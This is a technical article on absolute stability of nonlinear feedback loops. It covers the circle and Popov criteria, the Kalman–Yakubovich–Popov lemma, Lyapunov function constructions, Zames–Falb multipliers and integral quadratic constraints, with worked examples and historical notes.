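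*Circle and Popov Criteria* interprets the positivity theorem physically, as a nonlinear resistor connected to a passive electrical network, which can store and absorb energy but not generate it. For the sector [0, k], let the resistor carry the current φ at the voltage ky − φ. The sector inequality makes the product of current and voltage nonnegative, so the resistor only absorbs energy. The linear part then acts as a network with impedance 1 + kG(s). This network is passive if it is stable and the real part of its impedance is never negative. The circle criterion requires the real part to be strictly positive. V corresponds to the energy stored in the network, which the resistor and the network's own losses dissipate.

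### Disturbances and gain bounds

A system that is stable without disturbances can still have an unbounded response to them. Jayawardhana, Logemann and Ryan (2011), in *The Circle Criterion and Input-to-State Stability*, give the example x' = −x + x²d. Every solution decays to zero when d = 0, but with x(0) = 1 and the decaying disturbance d = 2e^(−t), the solution is x = e^t.

The circle criterion excludes this behaviour for disturbances added to the state equation. Guiver and Logemann (2022), in *The circle criterion for a class of sector-bounded dynamic nonlinearities*, prove that its usual conditions imply

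|x(t)| ≤ M(e^(−γt)|x(0)| + largest value of |d| up to time t)

for positive constants M and γ, a property that they call exponential input-to-state stability. The effect of the starting state dies out exponentially, and a small disturbance can move the state only a small distance.

In *On the Nyquist Criterion and the Scaled Relative Graph for SISO systems*, Krebbekx, Tóth and Das (2025) generalise the circle criterion so that a gain bound can be read directly off the Nyquist plot. They prove that when a disturbance is added to the input of φ, the resulting output of φ is at most 1/r times as large as the disturbance. Here r is the distance between the Nyquist plot and the forbidden disc, and the size of a signal is the square root of its total energy. In the running example with sector [0, 2], the plot is 1/4 away from the forbidden half-plane, so the gain is at most 4. With sector [0, 3],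 the distance falls to 1/12 and the bound rises to 12.

Krebbekx and his co-authors use scaled relative graphs in their proof. Such a graph represents an element as a set of complex numbers. For a pair of inputs, the magnitude of the number is the size of the output difference divided by the size of the input difference, and its angle is the angle between the two differences. For an element with slopes in [l, u], the set lies in the disc with diameter [l, u]. Earlier methods based on these graphs could wrongly classify unstable loops as stable when applied without a further condition. For example, they give a finite gain for the linear loop with L(s) = −2/(s² + s + 1), although the closed loop has an unstable pole. Krebbekx and his co-authors correct this by adding the encirclement count from Nyquist's test.

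### Nonlinearities that change with time

The sector inequality applies to each instant separately, so the proof also holds for functions φ(y, t) that change with time but stay in the sector. A time-varying gain can destabilise a loop that is stable for every fixed φ in the sector, and the need to rule this out accounts for part of the gap between the circle criterion and the linear limit.

The oscillator y'' + 0.1y' + (1 + h)y = 0, with time-varying gain h, has the linear part G(s) = 1/(s² + 0.1s + 1). The smallest real part of G(jω) is −1/0.21, so the circle criterion certifies the sector [0, k] for k < 0.21. The switching gain from the discussion of Aizerman's conjecture, now set to 0 while y moves away from zero and k while it returns, can sustain the oscillation once k reaches about 0.34. This schedule is the worst case because it always uses the allowed gain that turns the trajectory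 inward the least. For k between 0.21 and about 0.34, the oscillator therefore settles for every time-varying gain in the sector, but no quadratic Lyapunov function can prove it.

If φ is fixed, there is no upper limit at all. The energy

E = y'²/2 + y²/2 + ∫₀^y φ(s) ds

changes at the rate −0.1y'², so it decreases whenever the oscillator moves. The oscillator cannot stop anywhere except at y = 0, because y + φ(y) is nonzero elsewhere. It therefore settles for every fixed φ in the sector, however large k is. This argument fails for a time-varying φ, because the integral would then also change while y stands still.

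### Where the criterion is exact

Krebbekx and colleagues call the circle criterion exact to distinguish it from approximations such as harmonic balance. The term does not imply that a loop failing the test is unstable for some φ in the sector. Whether the criterion is necessary as well as sufficient depends on which feedback elements the class contains.

Guiver and Logemann prove that it is necessary and sufficient for a class of elements with memory. The output φ(t) of such an element may depend on the past of y as well as its present value, but not on its future. The element must satisfy the sector inequality only in accumulated form,

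∫₀ᵗ φ(τ)(ky(τ) − φ(τ)) dτ ≥ 0 for every input y and every t ≥ 0.

The theorem also assumes a mild continuity condition and a linear part without hidden unstable modes. Under these assumptions, the loop is globally asymptotically stable for every element in the class if and only if G is stable and Re G(jω) > −1/k for every ω.

For the running example, a simple filter shows why the limit of 4 cannot be raised for this class. Let the feedback element obey

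φ' = −φ + 4y, φ(0) = 0.

Then φ(4y − φ) = φφ', and the integral of this product from 0 to t is φ(t)²/2, which is never negative. So the filter belongs to the class with k = 4. The closed loop's characteristic equation, (s + 1)⁴ + 4 = 0, has roots at s = ±j, so the loop can oscillate forever at ω = 1, the frequency where Re G(jω) reaches −1/4. An actuator that responds with a lag behaves like this filter. It is outside the memoryless sector [0, 4] because its output can be nonzero when y = 0. Guiver and Logemann show that the frequency condition is necessary even if only linear filters are considered.

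At ω = 1 the filter multiplies a sine wave by the complex number 4/(1 + j) = 2 − 2j, which lies on the circle with diameter [0, 4]. This suggests how to correct Aizerman's conjecture. The conjecture becomes true if it requires the linear loop to be stable for every complex gain in the disc with diameter [l, u], not only for the real gains between l and u. Jayawardhana and colleagues connect this corrected version with the circle criterion.

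For real memoryless functions, whether fixed or changing with time, the criterion is in general sufficient but not necessary. The limits on k for the two examples differ by class as follows.

| Feedback elements in the class | Oscillator | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| With memory, sector inequality in accumulated form | 0.21 | 4 |
| Memoryless, may change with time | about 0.34 | between 4 and 8 |
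| Memoryless and fixed | no limit | 8 |
| Constant gains | no limit | 8 |

In some loops, all the classes have the same limit. Guiver and Logemann show that the frequency condition is necessary even for stability under constant gains alone if the centred linear part, G/(1 + kG/2), has its largest gain at a frequency where its response is real. This holds, for example, when its response to a brief pulse never changes sign, because the largest gain is then at ω = 0. The single neuron has this property. The criterion guarantees its stability for w < 1, and at w = 1 even the linear function g(x) = x keeps it from settling.

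## The Popov criterion and the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma

The circle criterion guarantees stability only up to 4 in the running example because it also covers feedback elements that have memory or change with time. For a fixed memoryless φ, the integral of φ(y) dy is zero over any cycle that returns y to its starting value, because the point (y, φ(y)) moves out and back along a single curve. The integral can be nonzero for elements that have memory or change with time.

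The filter φ' = −φ + 4y, which showed that the limit of 4 cannot be raised for elements with memory, does not have this property. For y = sin t, its output settles to φ = 2 sin t − 2 cos t, and the integral of φ dy over one cycle is −2π. Popov's criterion uses the property to raise the limit above 4.

### The Lur'e–Postnikov function

For the loop x' = Ax − Bφ(y), y = Cx, Lur'e and Postnikov proposed a Lyapunov function with an integral of the nonlinearity in it:

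V = xᵀPx + 2q ∫₀^y φ(s) ds, with q ≥ 0.

The integral is never negative for a φ in the sector [0, k], because φ(s) and s never have opposite signs. So V is positive away from the origin whenever P is positive definite. The integral changes at the rate φ(y)y', which contains φ but not its slope, so the method also works for functions with unbounded slopes, such as 5y·sin²(y).

Narendra and Taylor write in *Frequency Domain Criteria for Absolute Stability* (1973) that nobody knows exactly why Lur'e and Postnikov chose this form. They cite Lefschetz's observation that its great merit is that its derivative is still quadratic in the state and φ.

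The advantage over a purely quadratic function is easiest to see for φ(y) = hy, where the integral is hy²/2 and

V = xᵀ(P + qh·CᵀC)x.

The Lyapunov function here depends on h, unlike the single quadratic function of the circle criterion. Boyd and colleagues therefore describe P and q as a recipe for constructing a specific Lyapunov function once φ is known.

To differentiate V, substitute y' = C(Ax − Bφ):

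V' = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x − 2xᵀPBφ + 2qφC(Ax − Bφ).

The sector inequality makes 2φ(y − φ/k) nonnegative, so adding it gives an upper bound:

V' ≤ xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x − 2xᵀ(PB − Cᵀ − qAᵀCᵀ)φ − 2(1/k + qCB)φ².

The right-hand side is negative for every nonzero pair (x, φ) exactly when

```
[ AᵀP + PA               −PB + Cᵀ + qAᵀCᵀ ]
[ −BᵀP + C + qCA         −2(1/k + qCB)    ]  <  0.
```

This is an LMI in P and q together. With q = 0 it is the LMI of the circle criterion, up to scaling.

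As with the oscillator's energy function, the argument requires a φ that does not change with time.

### Popov's condition and the Popov plot

For a stable A, the LMI has a solution exactly when

Re[(1 + jωq)G(jω)] + 1/k > 0

at every frequency, including the limit ω → ∞. This is Popov's condition. If it holds for some q ≥ 0, the loop is absolutely stable in the sector [0, k]. The factor 1 + qs is the Popov multiplier, which replaces the output y by y + qy'.

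Since Re[(1 + jωq)G] = Re G − qω·Im G, the condition can be checked graphically. The Popov plot is the curve of ω·Im G(jω) against Re G(jω) for ω ≥ 0, since negative frequencies give the same points. The condition requires this curve to lie to the right of a straight line with slope 1/q that passes through −1/k on the horizontal axis. An engineer can rotate the line about −1/k until the curve lies entirely to its right, and then read q from the slope. A vertical line corresponds to q = 0, which gives the circle criterion.

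Narendra and Taylor show that q may also be negative, so that the line leans the other way, if k is finite and the linear loop with gain k is stable. V remains positive in this case. The integral is at most ky²/2, so for negative q

V ≥ xᵀ(P + qk·CᵀC)x.

The right-hand side is the value of V for φ(y) = ky. It decreases along trajectories of the stable linear loop with gain k, so by Lyapunov's theorem it must be positive definite.

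The Popov plot can wrongly indicate stability if the linear part has a direct path from input to output, which the standard form y = Cx excludes. Narendra and Taylor give the example G(s) = −1/2 + 1/(s + 1), whose Popov plot passes the test for arbitrarily large sectors even though the loop is unstable for every constant gain above 2. With a direct path, the value of G at infinite frequency, here −1/2, must also lie to the right of −1/k.

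### The running example and the limit of 8

For G(s) = 1/(s + 1)³ and q = 1, the multiplier cancels one of the three lags. With w = ω²,

Re[(1 + jω)G(jω)] = (1 − w²)/(1 + w)³.

Adding 1/8 and multiplying by 8(1 + w)³ turns the condition at k = 8 into

(w − 3)²(w + 1) ≥ 0.

This is true for every frequency, with equality only at w = 3. For k < 8, 1/k is larger than 1/8, so the strict condition holds and the loop is absolutely stable in the sector [0, k]. The loop with φ(y) = 5y·sin²(y) therefore settles. Since 8 is also the limit for linear feedback, no criterion can give a larger bound.

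The Popov plot starts at (1, 0), reaches its leftmost point at (−1/4, −1/4), crosses the horizontal axis at −1/8 and then returns to the origin. A vertical line must stay to the left of −1/4, which gives k < 4. A line of slope 1 (q = 1) through −1/8 passes above the leftmost point and touches the curve only where it crosses the axis, which raises the limit to k < 8. Choosing q = 1/2 or q = 2 instead lowers the limit to about 6.56 or 6.35, respectively.

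The University of Siena's example G(s) = 4/((1 + s)(1 + s/2)(1 + s/3)) behaves in the same way. The circle criterion covered a sector of about [0, 1.16]. With q = 6/11, Popov's condition at k = 2.5 becomes (w − 11)²(w + 36/11) ≥ 0, so the Popov criterion proves absolute stability for every sector up to the linear limit of 2.5.

Narendra and Taylor work out a family with a pure integrator, G(s) = 1/(s³ + a₃s² + a₂s) with positive coefficients, whose linear loop is stable for gains between 0 and a₂a₃. Let F = a₂a₃ − ε for a small positive ε. With q = a₃²/F, the condition at k = F reduces to

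(a₂ − w)² + εa₃ ≥ 0,

which always holds. The sector excludes gain 0, because the integrator would then not return to rest.

Aizerman's conjecture is true for all of these loops. Narendra and Taylor's general rule is that the Popov limit equals the linear limit if the whole plot lies to the right of its tangent at the axis crossing. Otherwise, the best line touches the plot twice, once above the axis and once below.

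For some loops no choice of q helps. Take

G(s) = s²/(s² + 0.5s + 1)².

The linear loop is stable for every k ≥ 0, because no gain puts a root of its characteristic equation on the imaginary axis. The smallest value of Re G is −1/2, which the plot reaches at ω ≈ 0.66 and ω ≈ 1.52, at one point above the real axis and one below. Tilting the Popov line in either direction leaves one of these points on the wrong side of it, so the circle and Popov criteria both give a limit of k = 2. For larger k, neither criterion decides whether the loop is absolutely stable.

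### The lemma

The step from the LMI to a condition on G(jω) is the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma. Kalman proved the following version in 1963. Let A be stable and (A, B) controllable, which means that some input can steer the state from any point to any other. Let h be a vector and γ ≥ 0 a number. Then a symmetric matrix P and a vector ℓ with

AᵀP + PA = −ℓℓᵀ and PB − h = √γ·ℓ

exist if and only if

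γ/2 + Re hᵀ(jωI − A)⁻¹B ≥ 0 for every real ω.

With h = Cᵀ + qAᵀCᵀ and γ = 2(1/k + qCB), the inequality is Popov's condition with ≥ in place of >. If this condition holds, then by the lemma some P satisfies the two matrix equations, and the upper bound on V' becomes −(ℓᵀx + √γ·φ)², which is never positive.

Control theorists call the pair of equations the Lur'e equation. In *A Generalization and a New Proof of the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov Lemma*, Gusev states the lemma as the equivalence of three conditions: the Lur'e equation has a solution, the corresponding matrix inequality has a solution, and the frequency condition holds.

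One direction of Kalman's proof takes a few lines of algebra. Let z = (jωI − A)⁻¹B, the steady response of the state to a unit sine wave at the input. Write AᵀP + PA as −[(−jωI − Aᵀ)P + P(jωI − A)], where the terms with jω cancel. Multiplying by z on the right and by its conjugate transpose on the left gives

2 Re(BᵀPz) = |ℓᵀz|².

Now replace PB by h + √γ·ℓ and rearrange:

γ + 2 Re(hᵀz) = |√γ − ℓᵀz|².

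The right-hand side is never negative, so the frequency condition follows. P drops out because xᵀPx returns to the same value after each cycle of a steady oscillation.

The proof of the other direction constructs ℓ and P from the frequency condition. The left-hand side of the last equation is a fraction with denominator |det(jωI − A)|² and a numerator that is a polynomial in ω². By assumption this polynomial is never negative, so it equals |θ(jω)|² for some polynomial θ with real coefficients. Kalman finds θ by computing the roots of the numerator, which come in pairs mirrored in the imaginary axis, and keeping one from each pair.

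The difference √γ·det(sI − A) − θ(s) has degree below n. Controllability guarantees that exactly one vector ℓ satisfies

ℓᵀ(sI − A)⁻¹B·det(sI − A) = √γ·det(sI − A) − θ(s).

With ℓ known, AᵀP + PA = −ℓℓᵀ is a set of linear equations for P. Kalman then checks the second equation by retracing the first half of the proof.

The running example with k = 8 and q = 1 is small enough to do by hand. Here γ = 1/4 and the numerator is (w − 3)²(w + 1)/4, so θ(s) = (s² + 3)(s + 1)/2. Subtracting it from (s + 1)³/2 leaves s² − 1, which equals (s + 1)² − 2(s + 1). Hence ℓ = (1, −2, 0), and the linear equations give P = diag(1/2, 2, 0). The Lyapunov function is

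V = x₁²/2 + 2x₂² + 2∫₀^{x₃} φ(s) ds,

and direct differentiation confirms that

V' = −(x₁ − 2x₂ + φ/2)² − 2φ(x₃ − φ/8).

Both terms are nonpositive for every φ in the sector [0, 8].

Two details remain: P has a zero in the place of x₃, and V' can be zero away from the origin. Since V never increases, x₁ and x₂ stay bounded, and so does x₃, because it follows x₂ with a lag. For such cases, Kalman's paper uses a theorem of LaSalle and Lefschetz, by which a bounded trajectory approaches a set of complete trajectories along which V' stays zero. If φ(y)/y < 8 for all y ≠ 0, V' can stay zero only while φ = 0 and x₁ = 2x₂. The equations x₁' = −x₁ and x₂' = −x₂ + x₁ then force x₁ = x₂ = 0, so x₃ decays exponentially. Such a trajectory is unbounded backwards in time unless x₃ = 0, which leaves only the origin. This argument also covers φ(y) = 8·tanh(y), whose slope at zero equals the linear limit.

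### Popov, Yakubovich and Kalman

Popov was the first to approach the Lur'e problem through the frequency response. His first papers on it appeared in Romanian in 1959. *Popov's Method and its Subsequent Development* cites two from that year, one of which already mentions systems with several actuators in its title. The result became widely known through a 1961 paper in the Soviet journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika*.

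Popov also proved that his condition must hold whenever a Lur'e–Postnikov function establishes stability, but he did not settle whether the condition guarantees that such a function exists. Yakubovich proved in 1962 that it does for the strict inequality, and Kalman's version covered the case of equality.

Kalman studied a loop that contains an integrator and in which φ need only have the same sign as its input. He proved that a function consisting of a quadratic form plus an integral is positive and nonincreasing for all such φ if and only if Popov's inequality holds for suitable nonnegative weights. He also gave a condition for convergence to the origin and a procedure for computing the function. This solved the problem of Lur'e as Kalman had defined it. In 1964 Gantmakher and Yakubovich, and independently Popov, extended the lemma to systems with several inputs.

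Russian authors usually call the lemma the frequency theorem. Матвеев, Фрадков and Шепелявый (2023), in *Очерк истории научной школы В.А. Якубовича*, a history of Yakubovich's school in Leningrad, trace it to the question of when one quadratic Lyapunov function works for a whole class of nonlinear systems. They stress that the lemma made the results exhaustive, meaning that for a given type of Lyapunov function, such as a quadratic form plus an integral, the frequency condition covers everything provable with functions of that type.

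The lemma is also closely connected to the S-procedure, though this connection took decades to discover. Around 2000, researchers found a proof of the lemma based on the theorem that the S-procedure is lossless in certain cases. *Kalman-Popov-Yakubovich lemma and the S-procedure* (Gusev and Likhtarnikov, 2006) reviews this work. Матвеев and colleagues describe another result of the same research, a version of the lemma for inequalities that hold only over a limited band of frequencies.

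### From curves to matrix computation

In the 1960s, engineers used the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma so that they could draw a Popov plot instead of solving matrix inequalities by hand, because the plot takes the same effort for a system of any order.

Computers made the opposite direction useful. A plot shows G only at sampled frequencies, so a narrow peak between two of them can violate the condition unnoticed. The LMI covers all frequencies with a finite number of unknowns, the n(n + 1)/2 independent entries of P and q. Because the LMI is linear in both P and q, a solver can find them together.

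By 1970, according to Boyd and colleagues, researchers knew that they could also solve the lemma's LMI through an algebraic Riccati equation. For γ > 0, eliminating ℓ from Kalman's two equations gives

AᵀP + PA + (PB − h)(PB − h)ᵀ/γ = 0,

a quadratic equation for P that standard algorithms solve. In 1971 Willems wrote that the importance of the LMI itself seemed "to be largely unappreciated" and suggested using it in computational algorithms. Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii did so in 1982. They turned the Lur'e problem with several nonlinearities into a convex optimisation problem and solved it with the ellipsoid algorithm, a method that is certain to find a solution if one exists but is slow in practice. Boyd and his co-authors believe that this was the first time anyone had formulated the search for a Lyapunov function as a convex problem and applied an algorithm guaranteed to solve it.

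### Stable loops that fail the test

For a single nonlinearity, the S-procedure and the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma make the frequency condition equivalent to the existence of a suitable Lur'e–Postnikov function, because the S-procedure is lossless with one constraint and the lemma is itself an equivalence. So if Popov's condition fails for every q, no Lur'e–Postnikov function can prove absolute stability in that sector, although a different kind of Lyapunov function might.

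Many researchers in the 1960s doubted that a system could be absolutely stable without satisfying Popov's condition. Liberzon quotes Aizerman's preface to the Russian translation of a book by Lefschetz, which says that everyone in the field was sure that the necessary and sufficient conditions "lie somewhere very close" to the known sufficient ones. In 1967 Yakubovich refuted the stronger belief that the frequency conditions are themselves necessary by constructing an absolutely stable system that does not satisfy Popov's condition.

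In 1973 Pyatnitsky added a sixth-order example in which Popov's criterion certifies only part of the range where the system is absolutely stable. He found it with a variational method, an approach that grew out of Bulgakov's problem of how far disturbances can build up in a system.

Barkin and Zelentsovskii (1981), in *The criterion of absolute stability for nonlinear control systems*, derived a frequency condition from a quadratic transformation of the state coordinates. In certain cases, this condition gives a larger stability region than Popov's criterion. A quadratic form in products of the state variables has degree four in the state, so such transformations lead to Lyapunov functions of degree higher than two.

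### Several nonlinearities

Now let y and φ be vectors, with each φᵢ depending only on its own yᵢ and lying in its own sector [0, kᵢ]. The Lyapunov function has one integral for each nonlinearity:

V = xᵀPx + 2Σᵢ λᵢ ∫₀^{yᵢ} φᵢ(s) ds, with λᵢ ≥ 0.

Each sector inequality also has its own weight τᵢ ≥ 0. Let Λ, T and K be the diagonal matrices with entries λᵢ, τᵢ and kᵢ. In the notation used here, the LMI of Boyd and colleagues is

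```
[ AᵀP + PA               −PB + CᵀT + AᵀCᵀΛ          ]
[ −BᵀP + TC + ΛCA        −2TK⁻¹ − ΛCB − BᵀCᵀΛ       ]  <  0.
```

A solution with P > 0 proves absolute stability. For fixed T and Λ, the lemma again gives an equivalent frequency condition. The matrix

TK⁻¹ + (T + jωΛ)G(jω)

must have a positive definite Hermitian part, the average of the matrix and its conjugate transpose, at every ω. With one nonlinearity and τ = 1, this is Popov's condition with q = λ.

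The matrices T and Λ must be diagonal because each φᵢ is constrained only in relation to its own input yᵢ. A product such as φ₁y₂ can have either sign, and the integral of φ₁(y₁) dy₂ is not a function of the state alone.

The separate weights can decide whether a proof succeeds. Consider two lags that drive each other with unequal strength:

x₁' = −x₁ − 9φ₂(x₂), x₂' = −x₂ + φ₁(x₁).

If V is the plain sum of the two integrals, V' contains the term −8φ₁φ₂. This can make V' positive if both sectors are [0, k] with k above 1/4. Giving the second integral the weight 9 cancels the product and leaves

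V' = −x₁φ₁ − 9x₂φ₂ ≤ 0.

Adding a small multiple of x₁² + x₂² completes the proof for every finite k.

The graphical method is no longer simple with several nonlinearities, because the condition involves a whole matrix at each frequency and the weights are unknown. Boyd and his co-authors note that the criteria of the 1960s did not extend usefully to such systems, and that earlier treatments left the user to choose an arbitrary scaling matrix. An LMI solver finds T and Λ along with P. This made the diagonal form practical for systems with many nonlinearities, including the recurrent networks to which researchers later applied it.

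The S-procedure is no longer exact when it combines several sector inequalities, so the LMI may have no solution even though a suitable V exists. In *On absolute stability of control systems incorporating several nonlinear stationary elements* (1987), Rapoport found necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of a Lyapunov function made of a quadratic form plus integrals. His *On one frequency criterion of absolute stability for control systems* (1989) gives a frequency criterion for the same purpose. However, Boyd and colleagues note that the number of LMIs in Rapoport's method grows exponentially with the number of nonlinearities, whereas the diagonal test needs only a single LMI with two weights per nonlinearity.

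## Slope restrictions, multipliers and integral quadratic constraints

A sector bound constrains each output of φ relative to the input at the same moment. A slope bound also relates outputs at different moments, because a function whose slope is never negative never gives a smaller output for a larger input. Tests that use this property can certify the stability of some loops that fail both the circle and Popov criteria.

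### Comparing values at different times

Let φ be nondecreasing, and let it turn the inputs y₁ and y₂ at two moments into the outputs w₁ and w₂. The larger input cannot give the smaller output, so

(y₁ − y₂)(w₁ − w₂) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives y₁w₁ + y₂w₂ ≥ y₂w₁ + y₁w₂. Pairing each output with its own input gives a sum of products at least as large as pairing them with the inputs swapped. The function y·sin²(y) lies in the sector [0, 1] but is not monotone, and it violates this inequality. It maps π/2 to π/2 and π to 0, so the original pairing gives π²/4 and the swapped pairing gives π²/2.

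The same holds for any reordering of a longer list. Turner, in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives this from the integral F of φ, which is convex because φ is nondecreasing. A convex function lies above its tangents, so F(b) ≥ F(a) + φ(a)(b − a). The proof applies this inequality at each moment i, with a as the input at that moment and b as the input that replaces it in the reordering, and sums the results. The F terms cancel because both lists contain the same inputs.

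For signals that die out, the reordering can be a shift in time by j steps:

Σᵢ yᵢwᵢ ≥ Σᵢ yᵢ₋ⱼwᵢ for every j.

A stronger version holds if the slopes of φ also have an upper bound k. Let x = y − w/k. Dividing the slope inequality Δw(kΔy − Δw) ≥ 0 by k gives Δx·Δw ≥ 0, so x and w are ordered in the same way, and x can replace y in all of these inequalities.

### The O'Shea–Zames–Falb test

Choose weights hⱼ ≥ 0 for the shifts j ≠ 0, with a total below 1. Multiplying each shift inequality by its weight and adding them gives

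Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − Σⱼ hⱼxᵢ₋ⱼ) ≥ (1 − Σⱼ hⱼ)·Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ ≥ 0.

The last step is the sector inequality. The bracket on the left is what comes out when x passes through the filter M(z) = 1 − Σⱼ hⱼz⁻ʲ, which is the multiplier. In the loop without disturbances, y = −Gw and therefore x = −(G + 1/k)w. If

Re[M(z)(1 + kG(z))] > 0 for all |z| = 1,

the left-hand side is negative for every nonzero w of finite energy, which contradicts the inequality. The full theorem adds disturbances and shows that those of finite energy produce responses of finite energy. For a stable linear part with finitely many states, this also makes the state converge to zero from any starting point.

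When all the weights are zero, the test reduces to the circle criterion. In continuous time the multiplier is M(s) = 1 − H(s), where the impulse response h(t) of H is nonnegative and has an integral below 1, and the real part must stay above some positive number at all frequencies. If φ is odd, like tanh, the weights may have either sign as long as their absolute values sum to less than 1.

The shift j can also be negative, in which case the filter uses future values of x. This is allowed because the filter is used only in the proof and never has to be built. Carrasco, Turner and Heath (2016), in *Zames–Falb multipliers for absolute stability*, credit R. P. O'Shea with introducing the multipliers in 1966 and extending them to future values a year later. Zames and Falb gave the first rigorous proof in 1968. They split M into a factor that uses only the past and one that uses only the future,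 and attached each to a different part of the loop.

Willems and Brockett developed the discrete-time theory, also in 1968, and allowed the weights to change with time. Engineers at the time preferred graphical tests, and about twenty years passed before Safonov and Wyetzner proposed a computer search for M. Later authors called the filters Zames–Falb multipliers and seldom cited O'Shea.

### Doubly hyperdominant matrices

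Willems and Brockett's version has a compact matrix form. Write the values of x and w as vectors, and ask for which matrices M the inequality wᵀMx ≥ 0 holds for every nondecreasing function through the origin. The answer is the doubly hyperdominant matrices, which satisfy two conditions:

- every entry off the diagonal is zero or negative;
- every row and every column has a sum of at least zero.

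The simplest example has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so wᵀMx = (x₁ − x₂)(w₁ − w₂). A diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries gives a weighted sum of sector inequalities. If every row and column of M sums to zero, M is a sum of matrices I − P with nonnegative weights, where each P is a permutation matrix, so wᵀMx ≥ 0 is a weighted sum of reordering inequalities.

The multiplier 1 − Σⱼ hⱼz⁻ʲ corresponds to an infinite matrix with 1 on the main diagonal and the constant weight −hⱼ along the j-th diagonal beside it. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Su, Seiler and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a matrix with time-varying weights can be used to show stability for a time-invariant G, so can one with constant weights. It also proves the converse of the reordering argument, that if two finite-energy signals w and x satisfy wᵀMx ≥ 0 for all these matrices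 M, they must be ordered in the same way.

The derivation does not require the index i to stand for time. If several neurons apply the same function, i can number the neurons instead, and a doubly hyperdominant matrix then relates their values at a single moment. If each neuron applies a different function, the matrix must be diagonal.

### Integral quadratic constraints

By the 1990s there were many such tests, each with its own proof. Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, put them into a common form. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is an inequality

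∫ [ŷ; ŵ]* Π(jω) [ŷ; ŵ] dω ≥ 0

that the input y and output w of an element always satisfy. Here ŷ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of the signals, the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and Π is a 2×2 matrix that may depend on frequency. For the loop y = −Gw with a stable G, the theorem guarantees stability if some ε > 0 satisfies

[−G(jω); 1]* Π(jω) [−G(jω); 1] ≤ −ε for every ω.

It also requires that the loop equations have a unique solution and that the constraint still holds when φ is multiplied by any number between 0 and 1. Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, describe the proof as a homotopy, or continuous deformation. It starts with φ set to zero, where the loop is stable because G is, and increases φ to full strength while the bound on the signals continues to hold.

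The circle, Popov and O'Shea–Zames–Falb tests all use the same matrix,

```
Π  =  [ 0      kM*        ]
      [ kM     −(M + M*)  ]
```

and the theorem's inequality reduces to Re[M(1 + kG)] ≥ ε/2. The tests differ only in the multiplier: M = 1 for the circle criterion, M = 1 + jωq for Popov's and M = 1 − H for O'Shea, Zames and Falb's. (Popov's multiplier grows without limit at high frequencies, so strictly speaking a bounded filter with a similar phase has to replace it.)

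An analyst can add IQCs with nonnegative weights, just like sector inequalities, to combine all the known constraints on an element in one test. The same method applies to a loop with several uncertain elements, since each element's constraints occupy their own block of a larger Π.

Seiler et al. point out that some IQCs hold only over infinite time. For example, if a multiplier uses the next value of x, a sum that stops at time T includes the value at T + 1 but not the term that would balance it, so the sum can be negative. This matters for constructing a Lyapunov function, which has to give a bound at every moment.

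### Where the circle and Popov criteria stop

The loop G(s) = s²/(s² + 0.5s + 1)² from the discussion of Popov's criterion belongs to a family that O'Shea used to test his multipliers:

G(s) = s²/(s² + 2ζs + 1)²,

where ζ is the damping ratio. For 0 < ζ ≤ 1, the loop is stable for every positive constant gain. Carrasco, Turner and Heath work through the case ζ = 0.6. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability up to k = 1.44 and the circle criterion up to 11.52. Popov's criterion again does no better, because its multiplier shifts the phase of 1 + kG in the same direction at all frequencies.

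O'Shea's multiplier shifts the phase down at low frequencies and up at high ones, as this loop requires. In the limiting case where its free parameter is zero, it is

M(s) = 2(1 − 1/(1 − s)) + s.

This adds two constraints. The term 1/(1 − s) has the impulse response eᵗ for t < 0 and zero afterwards, so it averages future values with total weight 1. The term s comes from Popov's multiplier. Direct calculation gives Re M(jω) = 2ω²/(1 + ω²), and the real part of M(jω)G(jω) is a nonnegative factor times

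(1 + (2ζ − 1)ω²)(ω² + 2ζ − 1).

Both brackets are positive for every ω > 0 when ζ ≥ 1/2, so Re[M(1 + kG)] is never negative, however large k is. O'Shea's small positive parameter brings the total weight below 1 and makes the inequality strict. For ζ = 0.6 the loop therefore settles for every φ with slopes between 0 and any finite k.

Some restriction on ζ is necessary. Carrasco and his co-authors simulated the loop with ζ = 0.1 and a saturation function of slope 2000, and found what appears to be a permanent oscillation. Since a suitable multiplier would prove the loop stable, none can exist for an unstable loop. The multipliers are limited by how fast their phase can change with frequency, and at ζ = 0.1 the phase would have to rise from about −88° to 88° within a factor of 100 in frequency.

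Finding a multiplier by computer is harder than checking one. The unknown dynamics of M multiply the unknown matrix P in the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, so the condition is no longer linear, and the total weight of h has no simple formula. Search methods avoid these problems by fixing the poles of M in advance or by replacing the total weight with an upper bound, but both approaches restrict the choice of multiplier. For ζ = 0.6, the loop is stable for every slope, yet the methods that Carrasco and his co-authors compared certified it only up to limits between about 20 and 400. For ζ = 0.25, the circle and Popov criteria certify the loop only up to k = 2, while the best search reached about 6.7 for odd functions.

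Searching for multipliers is easier in discrete time. In *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers*, Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018) use a finite number of weights hⱼ as the unknowns. The weights enter linearly, their total is a plain sum, and the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns the frequency condition into an LMI. Using finitely many weights loses no generality in principle, because a finite multiplier with enough weights can replace any other.

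### Carrasco's conjecture

For decades, nobody found a stronger test for slope-restricted functions than the O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers. Joaquin Carrasco conjectured that none exists, meaning that if no such multiplier works for a loop, some φ with slopes in [0, k] destabilises it. Wang, Carrasco and Heath (2017) stated the conjecture in *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers*, after finding that the phase limits that exclude a multiplier apply to known counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture. There was a further reason for the conjecture in discrete time, where the doubly hyperdominant matrices are the only matrices M for which wᵀMx ≥ 0 holds for every monotone function, so no larger class of multipliers of this type was left to try.

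Su and colleagues split a possible proof into three steps and completed two of them, the exact description of monotone functions by matrices and the reduction to constant weights. The third step is the S-procedure, where a proof would have to show that whenever no combination of the constraints certifies that the loop is stable, some monotone function makes it unstable. The available theorem covers only finitely many constraints, but monotone functions satisfy infinitely many.

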